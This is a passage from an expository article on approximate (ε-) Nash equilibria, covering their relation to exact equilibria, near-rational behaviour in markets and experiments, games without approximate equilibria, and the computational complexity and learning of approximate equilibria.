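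At top-left, the row player could gain only ε/2 by switching to bottom, and the column player would lose 1 by switching to right. Top-left is therefore an ε-equilibrium. But bottom gives the row player more than top whatever the column player does, so top is dominated. The column player's best reply to bottom is right, so the only Nash equilibrium is bottom-right, where each player gets 500.

Top-left is an ε-equilibrium only because the row player is assumed to ignore a gain of ε/2. It also depends on the column player almost always choosing left. With ε = 0.01, if the column player chooses right more than once in 100,000 games, the row player can gain more than ε by switching from top, so the pair of strategies is no longer an ε-equilibrium.

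In a fixed finite game, a small enough ε rules out such outcomes. If the extra payoff in the bottom-left cell stays at 0.005, top-left stops being an ε-equilibrium once ε falls below 0.005. More generally, if a sequence of ε-equilibria converges as ε shrinks to zero, the limit is an exact equilibrium. But no single ε is small enough for every game, because another game can always have a smaller extra payoff.

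In matching pennies, by contrast, ε-equilibria stay close to the exact one. Suppose the matcher's coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + a and the other player's with probability 1/2 + b. The matcher can gain 2|b| − 4ab by deviating, and the other player can gain 2|a| + 4ab. In an ε-equilibrium neither gain exceeds ε, so adding them gives |a| + |b| ≤ ε. With ε = 0.01, each coin must land heads between 49 and 51 per cent of the time.

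Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues point out in *On nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games* that predicting play may be impossible even in principle if some ε-equilibria are far from the exact ones. They study games in which every ε-equilibrium lies within a set distance of an exact equilibrium.

When a game can go on forever, the limit of ε-equilibria can be a bad strategy. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, a single player may stop in any period t and collect a reward whose value, discounted to the start of the game, is 1 − δ²ᵗ, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.95, stopping in period 90 is worth 0.9999, so no other plan improves on it by more than 0.0001. A smaller ε requires a later stopping date, and in the limit the player never stops and earns nothing.

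### Exact equilibria of slightly different games

The main defence of outcomes like top-left is that the analyst may have the payoffs slightly wrong. If the row player's true payoff in the bottom-left cell is 1 instead of 1 + ε/2, top-left is an exact equilibrium, so an analyst who knows payoffs only to within ε/2 cannot rule it out.

For static games, the results of Mailath and colleagues come down to two statements about a game G:

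1. If a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium of some game whose payoffs all lie within ε/2 of those in G, it is an ε-equilibrium of G.
2. If a profile of pure strategies is an ε-equilibrium of G, it is a Nash equilibrium of some game whose payoffs all lie within ε/2 of those in G.

The first statement is the first section's point about errors in a model's payoffs, with each error at most ε/2. To prove the second, let γ be the most that a given player can gain by deviating. We can remove this gain by adding γ/2 to the player's payoff when everyone follows the profile and subtracting γ/2 from every payoff the player could get by deviating alone. Since γ is at most ε, no payoff changes by more than ε/2.

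The second statement fails for mixed strategies. Mailath and colleagues give a game in which the row player earns exactly 1 more from bottom than from top, whatever the column player does. A row player who chooses top with probability ε loses only ε on average, so this can be part of an ε-equilibrium. But if every payoff changes by at most ε/2, bottom is still better by at least 1 − ε, so no exact equilibrium of a nearby game gives top positive probability.

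The problem comes from rare mistakes that lose a lot of payoff, which the stricter, well-supported version of ε-equilibrium excludes. In that version, as in Dilmé's proof, bonuses of at most ε make all the actions in use equally good. Subtracting ε/2 from every payoff then keeps all the changes within ε/2, so the second statement also holds for well-supported equilibria in mixed strategies.

Errors accumulate when payoffs arrive over many periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of ε/2 in each period's payoff can add up to 10ε over infinitely many periods. An exact equilibrium of the nearby game may then be only a 20ε-equilibrium of the model.

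Mailath and colleagues show that an analyst who looks only at the exact equilibria of the best available model can miss what players actually do. Suppose a single player gets 0 from L and ε/2 from R in the model, but the true payoffs are the other way round. The model's only exact equilibrium is R, but the player will choose L. Both actions are ε-equilibria of the model.

This argument justifies listing an outcome as possible, but does not show that it is likely. The list for the game above contains one outcome that pays 1 and another that pays 500. For an analyst who wants only outcomes that survive every small change in the payoffs, Mailath and colleagues instead recommend a version of strategic stability, a concept Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986.

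The same reasoning weakens a common way of choosing between equilibria. If the table had 1 in place of 1 + ε/2, top-left and bottom-right would both be Nash equilibria. A theorist might argue for bottom-right by adding a small amount η to the bottom-left payoff, which stops top-left from being a Nash equilibrium however small η is. But top-left is still an η-equilibrium of the altered game, so the argument works only if the row player responds to a gain of η.

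Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, prove a general version. For any equilibrium of a game, possibly one with private information, and any sequence of altered games that approaches the original, the altered games have ε-equilibria that converge to that equilibrium. In general these are *ex ante* ε-equilibria, meaning that players measure the gain from deviating before they learn their private information, so a player of a rare type may have a lot to gain. If beliefs in the altered games converge strongly enough, the gain is small for almost every type. Jackson and colleagues conclude that selecting equilibria by altering the game is not robust to slight departures from exact best replies.

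### Small losses and large effects on a market

In 1985 George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the term *near-rational* for behaviour that leaves a person only slightly worse off than the best choice would. They argued that it can still have substantial effects on the economy as a whole, because a profit curve is flat at its highest point.

Let V(q) be a firm's profit from output q, and let q* be the best output. Since the slope of V is zero at q*, producing q* + h instead costs the firm approximately

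½ |V″(q*)| h².

Suppose market conditions change by a small amount d, which moves a firm's best output in proportion to d. A firm that keeps its old output incurs a *second-order* loss, proportional to d², which is much smaller than d. But if many firms do the same, the error in total output is *first-order*, proportional to d.

In the Cournot market with cost q²/2, suppose there are so many firms that each takes the price as given, and let the price be 1 + d minus average output. Before demand rises, d is zero and each firm produces 1/2. If all the firms adjust, each firm's output and the price both become (1 + d)/2. If none adjusts, the price rises to 1/2 + d, and a single firm could gain d²/2 by raising its output.

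| Rise in demand, d | Price if all adjust | Price if none adjusts | What each firm gives up | Share of the profit it could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.00005 | 0.04% |

When the change in demand is ten times smaller, each firm's loss is a hundred times smaller, but the error in the price is only ten times smaller. In an ε-equilibrium where firms tolerate a loss of 1 per cent of their equilibrium profit, average output can be 5 per cent too high or too low. If they tolerate 0.01 per cent, it can still be off by 0.5 per cent. The distance from the exact equilibrium is proportional to the square root of ε, so as ε falls it shrinks much more slowly than in matching pennies.

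Firms that do adjust can dampen the effect. If half of them keep their old output, the others respond to the high price by expanding, and the price ends up only d/6 above its equilibrium value instead of d/2. But where firms want to follow one another, as price-setters often do, a few inert firms can make the rest adjust less than they otherwise would.

The effect on welfare depends on whether firms have market power. In this competitive market, equilibrium output maximises the total gains from trade, so a small error in output also reduces those gains by only a second-order amount. Firms with market power already produce too little, and each unit they fail to produce is worth more to buyers than it costs to make. Akerlof and Yellen studied markets of this second kind, where a firm that keeps its price unchanged when the money supply falls loses little, but output and employment can fall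 considerably.

### How much people give up in experiments

Only data can show which values of ε are realistic. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) compared what subjects earned with what they could have earned. They assumed that people learn from experience but see only the consequences of their own choices, so an action can be the best one given what a player has seen even though another would have paid more. Across three experiments with stakes of $2 to $30, the average loss was between $0.03 and $0.64 per player.

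David Levine's book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* (2012) uses several well-known experiments to explain where such losses come from. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other rejects it, both get nothing. If responders are selfish, proposers who must divide the money in steps of 5 cents should ask for at least $9.95. In the tenth round of an American experiment that Alvin Roth and three co-authors published in 1991, 13 of 27 proposers offered half. Another 11 offered between $4.00 and $4.75, and responders rejected 27 per cent of those offers. The other three offered $3.00 or less, and responders rejected two of those offers.

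The exact prediction was thus wrong by nearly $5, but the average loss was $0.99 per player. Responders knowingly gave up about $0.34 of this by rejecting offers. Almost all the rest came from proposers who misjudged which offers responders would accept. A proposer who always offers half never learns whether a slightly lower offer would have been accepted. The total is higher than the range in the 1997 paper, probably because it includes losses that players could not have detected.

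In the best-shot game, two players contribute in turn to a benefit that depends only on the larger contribution. A player who contributes $3.28 while the other contributes nothing nets $0.42, and the other gets $3.70. The first player should therefore contribute nothing and leave the second to pay. Prasnikar and Roth (1992) found that first players who knew that both players faced the same payoffs contributed nothing in the last eight of ten rounds. When subjects knew only their own payoffs, most matches still ended with one player paying $3.28 and the other nothing, but the first player paid in more than half of these. By paying, the first player lost $3.28 if the second would otherwise have paid. But a first player who expects the second to contribute nothing does best by paying $3.28, and sees nothing afterwards to correct that belief.

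Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1992) had two players take turns to grab 80 per cent of a pot or pass, with the pot doubling after each pass. In every Nash equilibrium the first player grabs at once, but only 8 per cent did so. Of the players who reached the fourth and last move, 18 per cent passed, giving up $1.60 so that the other player would get $5.60 more. The average loss among everyone who reached that move was only $0.29, but the passing was enough to change the other player's best strategy. On the third move, grabbing paid $1.60 and passing paid about $1.81 on average, so selfish players lost money by grabbing too early, although the exact theory implies that they lose by waiting.

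Players' choices can also be far from equilibrium even when their losses are small. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) had subjects play three versions of matching pennies once each, changing only the row player's payoff in the top-left cell. In Nash equilibrium, the row player's probabilities must keep the column player indifferent, so the row player should mix 50–50 in all three versions. The last two columns of the table show how much each side could have gained, on average, against the other side's actual choices.

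| Top-left payoff | Chose top: Nash | Chose top: observed | Chose left: Nash | Chose left: observed | Row player's loss | Column player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 90.9% | 80% | 0.4 | 6.7 |

In the second version, slightly more column players chose left than in equilibrium, which made top the better choice for the row players. Nearly all of them chose it, so the share choosing top was 46 percentage points from its equilibrium value, yet the row players lost almost nothing. The column players lost about 8 per cent of what they could have earned. Exact equilibrium fails this test, but the observed behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with quite a small ε.

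With many players, large mistakes by a few people can matter more than small ones by everybody. Levine's example is an auction of a jar of pennies. With about thirty bidders, a jar worth $3 typically sells for about $10, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated its contents most. The winner loses $7, which averages only 23 cents per bidder. In an exact equilibrium bidders would not lose money on average, since each can bid nothing.

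These results suggest that a realistic ε in the laboratory is often several per cent of the money at stake, and sometimes about 10 per cent. The 4 per cent tolerance in the earlier cartel calculations is modest by that standard. But in the competitive market above, a tolerance of 10 per cent of profit would allow output 16 per cent away from equilibrium. The evidence comes from students playing for small sums, however, and a firm with millions at stake has more reason to work out its best reply.

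Levine himself complains that ε-equilibrium allows too much. In the ultimatum game with ε = $0.99, half the proposers offering $5.00 is an approximate equilibrium, and so is all of them offering $0.05. Fudenberg and Levine found that small losses implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of their three experiments. In *Whither Game Theory* (2016), they suggest using theories of learning to predict which equilibria people will reach.

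McKelvey and Palfrey's *quantal response equilibrium* (1995) also allows mistakes but makes sharper predictions than epsilon-equilibrium. Players use every action with some probability, and the ratio of the probabilities of two actions is exp(λ × the difference in their payoffs). When λ is zero, players choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach best replies. Players therefore make mistakes that lose them more less often, which fits the data from a voting experiment that Levine ran with Palfrey. Individual voters made many mistakes, but turnout was close to the equilibrium prediction because when some people voted too much, others had a reason to stay at home. In Goeree and Holt's games, adding some noise moves the prediction towards the observed choices, but more noise moves it back towards 50–50 before it reaches them.

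The losses have more than one cause. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked subjects how much they valued each outcome and what they expected others to do. Selfish players in the pot-grabbing game passed early because they correctly expected altruistic opponents to pass back, so their apparent mistake was a best reply. But many people who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma knew that cooperating would bring them an outcome they liked less. Correcting the analyst's payoffs would remove the first kind of loss but not the second.

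Levine's later *Theory and Long Term Play in Experimental Economics* covers 29 treatments of nine games, with subjects who had played at least nine times. It compares predicted and actual total earnings as a rough guide to dollars lost per hour. This tests a theory's predictions, not how close each player is to a best reply. By this measure, the usual variants of Nash equilibrium do poorly in a wide range of experiments. Levine fits the data better by assuming that a third of the players are selfish, a third choose more or less at random, and a third will give up as much as $1 over a session to help the group reach a better outcome.

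### Games with no approximate equilibrium

Allowing approximate equilibria does not guarantee that one exists. The game of naming the larger number, from the first section, has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. If the winner gets 1, the loser 0 and each player 1/2 for a tie, instead of the loser paying the winner, the same argument gives a threshold of 1/2. At ε = 1/2, any pair of equal numbers is an ε-equilibrium, so the game goes from having none to having infinitely many. If the rules cap the numbers at a million, naming a million is an exact equilibrium for both players.

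A game can lack an exact equilibrium for reasons other than an unlimited set of actions. In 2003 Robert Simon described a three-player game with private information and a continuum of possible states of the world. It has ε-equilibria for every positive ε but no exact equilibrium in measurable strategies. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, constructs a game with two players and two actions that lacks even a measurable ε-equilibrium when ε is small enough.

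In essence, each player in Hellman's game knows an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. A player with the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … faces an opponent whose sequence is x₁, x₂, …. The player wants to copy the opponent's action if x₀ is plus and do the opposite if it is minus. The opponent's best action depends in the same way on a player whose sequence starts at x₂, and so on. Reversing any sign, however far along the sequence, therefore reverses the first player's best action.

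A measurable strategy cannot behave like this. For any measurable strategy in pure actions, some rule that depends on only finitely many signs, say the first thousand, gives the same action for nearly all sequences. But changing sign 1,001 changes the correct action and leaves the rule's action the same. In every pair of sequences that differ only in that sign, the rule is wrong for one, so it is wrong half the time.

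Randomising does not help, because in an exact equilibrium a player randomises only if the opponent does so with exactly the right probability, and that probability differs for plus and minus. So at most half of the players who face a randomising opponent can randomise themselves. Repeating the argument along the sequence reduces the share who randomise to a quarter, an eighth and eventually zero. A player who takes the wrong action against a predictable opponent loses at least 0.1 on average, which is more than a very small ε allows.

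Hellman describes an exact equilibrium of the game in non-measurable strategies, but such strategies have no well-defined expected payoffs. The game still has no ε-equilibrium after any small enough change in the payoffs or in the players' beliefs, so slight errors in the payoffs do not explain why it has none.

Treating each possible sequence as a separate player turns the example into a game with a continuum of players and no ε-equilibrium. This is consistent with Schmeidler's theorem, which assumes that no single player can affect anyone else's payoff, because here each player's payoff depends on one particular opponent. Hellman measures each player's gain after the player learns the sequence. The requirement is weaker if players instead average their gains over all sequences beforehand, and Hellman left open whether every such game then has an ε-equilibrium.

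John Harsanyi proved in 1967 that games with private information always have an exact equilibrium if they have finitely many players, actions and states. Economists often replace a large finite set of states with a continuum to make the calculations easier. Hellman's example is a reason to check whether the simplified game still has an equilibrium, even an approximate one.

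## Why algorithms look for approximate equilibria

Nash's theorem says that every finite game has an equilibrium, but not how to find one. With three or more players, a computer may not be able to write the answer down exactly. Suppose that A, B and C each decide whether to join a venture, and that staying out pays nothing. A earns 1/2 by joining, but loses 1/2 if B and C both join too. B and C each pay 1.5 to join, and each gets back 2 if A joins, plus another 1 if the other joins. In the only equilibrium, B and C each join with probability 1/√2, which is irrational and so has no finite decimal form.

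Let B join with probability q and C with probability r, so that A expects 1/2 − qr from joining. If this is positive, A joins for certain, which makes joining profitable for both B and C, and A then loses. If it is negative, A stays out, B and C have no reason to join, and A would gain by joining. So qr must equal 1/2. If B joined for certain, C would join half the time and so would have to break even, which happens only if A joins with probability 1/4. B would then lose 0.5 on average. The same holds with B and C exchanged, so both must randomise and break even. If A joins with probability p, this means 2p + r = 1.5 and 2p + q = 1.5, so q and r both equal 1/√2, about 0.707, and p is about 0.396. This is the game's only equilibrium, and 1/√2 cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers.

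If we round the probabilities to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, B and C still break even exactly. A would expect 0.01 from joining for certain and now expects 0.004, so A could gain only 0.006 by switching. An algorithm that accepts a 0.006-equilibrium can stop there. Finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium is much more demanding. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2010 that, with three players, it is at least as hard as some arithmetic problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

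Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Once we know which actions each player uses, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations. The hard part is finding those actions, because a player with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of them to use.

### Following a line to its end

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. To show that a problem probably has no fast algorithm, they usually show that it is as hard as the problems in a well-studied class. The best-known class, NP, does not suit the problem of finding an equilibrium, because its hardest problems are to decide whether a solution exists, and an equilibrium always exists.

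In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class that does suit them, PPAD, using a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle has two circuits that each take a string of n zeros and ones. One computes the string's successor and the other its predecessor. String x is linked to string y if the first circuit outputs y when given x and the second outputs x when given y. These links form lines and loops. The string of all zeros has a successor but no predecessor, so a line starts there, and it must end because there are finitely many strings. The task is to find its end, or either end of any other line. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ strings, and a computer that followed the line at a billion steps a second could need 40 trillion years.

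PPAD contains every problem that a computer can quickly translate into this puzzle. Finding a two-player equilibrium is one of them, because the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an exact equilibrium by following such a line, which can be exponentially long. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if the puzzle can also be quickly translated into it, so that a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for everything in the class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium to within a tiny ε is PPAD-complete for games with several players. Chen and Deng, in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, then proved the same for exact equilibria of two-player games.

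PPAD-completeness is evidence that a problem is hard, but it is not proof, since nobody has shown that End of the Line has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes, however, that standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no such algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems.

A small tolerance does not remove the difficulty. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), by Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, shows that no algorithm finds ε-equilibria in time polynomial in both the number of actions and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026), by Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, shows that the problem stays PPAD-hard even when every payoff is 0 or 1 and each row and column of the payoff tables has at most three 1s. With at most two 1s, it can be solved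 in polynomial time. These results do not cover the case where ε stays fixed, at 0.1 for example, as the games grow.

### A 1/2-equilibrium in three steps

From here on, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so every pair of strategies is a 1-equilibrium. Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou found in 2006 that three steps are enough to halve this:

1. Pick any row i.
2. Find the column player's best reply to i, and call it j.
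3. Find the row player's best reply to j, and call it k.

The row player then plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and the column player always plays j. Row k is a best reply to j, so the row player loses nothing when playing k and at most 1 when playing i, which averages to at most 1/2. Column j is a best reply to i, so the column player would gain nothing by switching columns against i and at most 1 against k, which also averages to at most 1/2. These strategies form a 1/2-equilibrium, however many actions the game has.

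In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, the guarantee is tight. If the matcher starts with heads, the other player's best reply is tails, and the matcher's best reply to tails is also tails. The matcher therefore tosses a fair coin against an opponent who always shows tails, and earns 1/2 on average, whereas always showing tails would earn 1.

No method that gives each player only a handful of actions can keep the possible gain from deviating below 1/2 in every game. Suppose we fill a large table at random, with each cell giving 1 to one player and 0 to the other. If both players use few actions, some row almost certainly wins against every column in use, and some column wins against every row in use. Each player could therefore earn 1 by deviating. Their payoffs add up to 1, so one of them earns at most 1/2 and could gain at least 1/2. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification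 for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, trace this argument to Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi. The argument works as long as the number of actions in use is somewhat below log₂ n, where n is the number available.

### Sampling a small equilibrium

For any fixed ε, a game with n actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses a number of actions at most proportional to log n. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Mehta proved this in 2003 with the sampling method that Azrieli and Shmaya, and later Dilmé, applied to other games. The method starts from an exact equilibrium and draws k actions at random from each player's lottery. Each player then chooses one of their k draws with equal probability.

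By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that a given action's payoff against the sample differs from its payoff against the original lottery by more than ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−kε²/2). There are 2n actions to check, so some set of draws has no such error if

4n·exp(−kε²/2) < 1, that is, k > 2·ln(4n)/ε².

As in Dilmé's proof, every drawn action then earns within ε of the best possible payoff, so the new strategies are a well-supported ε-equilibrium. When ε is 0.1, 3,041 draws per player are enough for a million actions, and 4,422 are enough for a billion.

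The algorithm does not need to know the equilibrium that the proof starts from. It can try every possible list of k draws for each player until it finds a pair that gives an ε-equilibrium, and the proof shows that such a pair exists. The running time is n raised to a power of order log(n)/ε². This is not polynomial, because the exponent grows with n, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential and is called *quasi-polynomial*. The search is still infeasible in practice, since with a million actions and ε = 0.1, each player has more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible lists.

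### The best guarantees in polynomial time

Between 2006 and 2008, the best ε that a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee for two players fell from 0.75 to 0.5, then to 0.382, 0.364 and 0.3393. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached the last figure with an algorithm that adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of the two gains they could make by changing strategy. When no small adjustment reduces it further, the algorithm combines the resulting strategies with others found along the way. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022) refined this method to reach 1/3 in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*.

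In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li 2026) lowered the figure to 0.30954. This required a new algorithm, because the old ones reach their worst-case figures in some games. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex to propose and refine the algorithm and develop the proof. Codex worked within LegoNE, a framework that builds algorithms from standard steps such as "find a best reply" and "mix two strategies". Each step guarantees certain inequalities between payoffs, such as those in the proof of the three-step method. LegoNE takes the payoffs as unknowns and calculates how large a gain the inequalities permit, by solving a single optimisation problem whose size does not depend on the number of actions in the game.

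The same month, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) got ε below 1/3 for symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and the same payoff function. The method starts from a side game that also explains where 1/3 comes from. Let u(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against y. In the side game, one player names two actions, i and j, the other names one action, k, and the first player wins u(i, k) − u(k, j) from the second. This is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so it is easy to solve by linear programming. Let v be the most the first player can guarantee.

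- The second player has a strategy x that holds the first to v, so u(i, x) − u(x, j) ≤ v for all i and j. Since u(x, x) is at least the lowest u(x, j), nobody can gain more than v when both players of the original game use x.
- The first player has strategies a and b, one for each named action, with u(a, k) ≥ u(k, b) + v for every k. Setting k = b gives u(a, b) ≥ v, and setting k = a gives u(a, a) ≥ u(a, b) + v ≥ 2v. No payoff exceeds 1, so nobody can gain more than 1 − 2v when both use a.

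The smaller of v and 1 − 2v is at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then adjust a by mixing in a strategy that gives the most tempting deviations low payoffs. One adjustment lowers the guarantee to 0.323, thirteen lower it to 0.3, and enough adjustments bring it as close as desired to 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293.

| Type of game | Best ε in polynomial time | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.3095 (2026) | 0.3333 |
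| Two players, symmetric | 0.2929 (2026) | 0.3333 |
| Two players, well-supported equilibrium | 0.5 (2022) | 0.6528 |
| Three players | 0.5 (2026) | 0.6 |

Most of these figures are limits that an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to. They are worst-case guarantees, so an algorithm may do much better on a typical game. Still, a gain of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large, several times the losses that Levine and others measured in the laboratory.

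### How small ε can get

Finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is unlikely to be PPAD-complete when ε is fixed. If End of the Line could be reduced to this problem on a game of polynomial size, the sampling algorithm would solve it in quasi-polynomial time, but most theorists believe that End of the Line takes exponential time. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, stated this belief as a formal conjecture, *ETH for PPAD*, named after the exponential time hypothesis for logic problems.

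Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, under this conjecture, the sampling algorithm is essentially optimal for some fixed ε. The proof encodes a puzzle of size n as a game with about N = 2^√n actions per player. Since n = (log₂ N)², the 2ⁿ steps that the puzzle requires equal N raised to the power log₂ N, which is the running time of the sampling algorithm up to small factors in the exponent. The encoding uses error-correcting codes, so the right answer can be recovered even when a player is slightly off.

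Rubinstein's ε is a very small constant that nobody has calculated. Theorists do not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for values of ε between that constant and 0.3095. For an ε that shrinks as the game grows, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed that the exponent log(n)/ε² is also essentially the best possible. Earlier methods gave a lower bound of only log(n)/ε on the exponent. Golowich generated the result with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

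These lower bounds depend on conjectures, one of which was modelled on a conjecture that was refuted in October 2026. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent is smaller than n by a factor of roughly √(log n), and that Anthropic followed with its own paper. Deng and colleagues explain that ETH for PPAD survives because its original wording allows for savings of this size.

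An old algorithm for k players guarantees ε = 1 − 1/k, which approaches the trivial value of 1 as k grows. Deng and colleagues show that, under ETH for PPAD, for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. Their proof turns a game that is hard at a tiny ε into one that is hard at a large ε, such as 0.9. Each player of the new game submits a sequence of action combinations from the original game, and a filter repeatedly discards those that do badly against the others' submissions. A player earns 1 if their sequence survives intact and 0 otherwise. The filter is so strict that the average payoff must be close to zero. But unless the submissions reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player could gain nearly 1 by switching to a sequence that almost certainly survives. The result holds even if the definition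 of ε-equilibrium is relaxed to let any fixed share of players below 100 per cent be far from their best replies.

### Requiring every action to be good

The three-step method can make a player use a very bad action. In matching pennies, it makes the matcher show heads half the time against an opponent who always shows tails, so the strategies are well supported only at ε = 1.

When ε is tiny, we can turn an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one by deleting bad actions. Suppose each player could gain at most η by deviating. Each player then puts a total probability of at most η/t on actions that are worse than the best by more than t. Deleting those actions and rescaling the rest changes the difference between any two of the opponent's payoffs by at most 2η/t, so the remaining actions are within t + 2η/t of the best. With t = ε/2 and η = ε²/8, this bound equals ε, so an ε²/8-equilibrium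 yields a well-supported ε-equilibrium. For small constants, the two versions are therefore about equally hard to find.

Converting an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one does not help at the values that polynomial-time algorithms can reach. Starting from 0.3095, the conversion guarantees a well-supported equilibrium only at 1.57, while any strategy profile already achieves 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Well-supported equilibria therefore need their own algorithms. After a decade in which the best guarantee moved only from 0.667 to 0.653, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) lowered it to 1/2.

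The gap between the two versions is widest in networks of many players who each have two actions and interact with only a few neighbours. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player's average payoff is halfway between the payoffs of the two actions, so nobody can gain more than 1/2 by switching. Finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2, and finding a well-supported one is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1. Deng and colleagues credit both results to Deligkas and three co-authors, who derived them from a problem that *Pure-Circuit* (2022) introduced as a convenient starting point for such proofs.

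### Crowds are easier than networks

Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that even on a simple network, where each player has two actions and three neighbours, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant ε. The 2015 article that introduced ETH for PPAD also conjectured that the problem stays hard when a small fraction of the players may ignore their best replies, which is the (ε, δ)-equilibrium of the first section. This conjecture is known as *PCP for PPAD*, and OpenAI announced a proof of it in 2026. Golowich's lower bound assumes both ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD, so with this proof it would depend only on ETH for PPAD.

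Anonymous games with few actions are much easier, because a computer can search through head counts instead of strategy profiles. Suppose n players choose between two actions, and exactly k of them choose action 1. A player who chooses action 1 sees k − 1 others doing so, and a player who chooses action 2 sees k. For each k, the computer finds each player's acceptable actions, meaning those within ε of a best reply. A pure ε-equilibrium with this head count exists if everyone has at least one acceptable action, at most k players accept only action 1, and at least k players accept action 1. With 1,000 players, the search takes about a million checks (1,001 head counts for each of 1,000 players), whereas there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pure profiles. By Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem, the search succeeds when ε is at least four times the influence of one player on another's payoff.

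With m actions there are roughly n^(m−1) head counts, which is still polynomial in n if m is fixed. But if payoffs change steeply with the head count, as in Carmona's game of conformists and contrarians, there may be no pure ε-equilibrium. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that a polynomial-time algorithm still finds a mixed one, for any fixed ε and any fixed number of actions. They prove that every player's probabilities can be rounded to multiples of a small fixed fraction with almost no effect on the distribution of the head count. The algorithm then only has to determine how many players use each of a limited number of mixed strategies.

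Near-exact equilibria appear harder to compute. In 2015 Xi Chen, David Durfee and Anthi Orfanou proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of an anonymous game with seven actions is PPAD-complete if ε is exponentially small in the number of players n. In 2017 Yu Cheng, Ilias Diakonikolas and Alistair Stewart found a threshold near 1/n. For a fixed number of actions, a polynomial-time algorithm can reach any ε that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/n. An algorithm that reached an ε shrinking slightly faster than 1/n would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for every polynomially small ε. Efficient algorithms can thus find equilibria accurate to about one player's influence, but much greater accuracy may not be possible in polynomial time.

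### Learning and exploitability in poker

In two-player zero-sum games, players can find an approximate equilibrium by playing repeatedly and adjusting. A player's average *regret* after T rounds is how much more the player would have won per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Let x and y be the row and column players' average strategies over the T rounds, u(x, y) what the row player wins from the column player when they play x and y, and w the row player's average winnings per round.

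If the row player's regret is at most ε, every row has a payoff of at most w + ε against y. If the column player's regret is at most ε, x has a payoff of at least w − ε against every column. So u(x, y) is at least w − ε, and the row player can gain at most (w + ε) − (w − ε) = 2ε by deviating from x. The same bound holds for the column player, so the average strategies x and y are a 2ε-equilibrium.

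Simple rules can make a player's average regret approach zero. One such rule assigns each action a weight, chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights, and after each round raises the weights of the actions that would have done well. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the right rate of adjustment keeps average regret after T rounds below √(ln n/(2T)). For a game with 1,000 actions, about 138,000 rounds reduce average regret to 0.005, which gives a 0.01-equilibrium.

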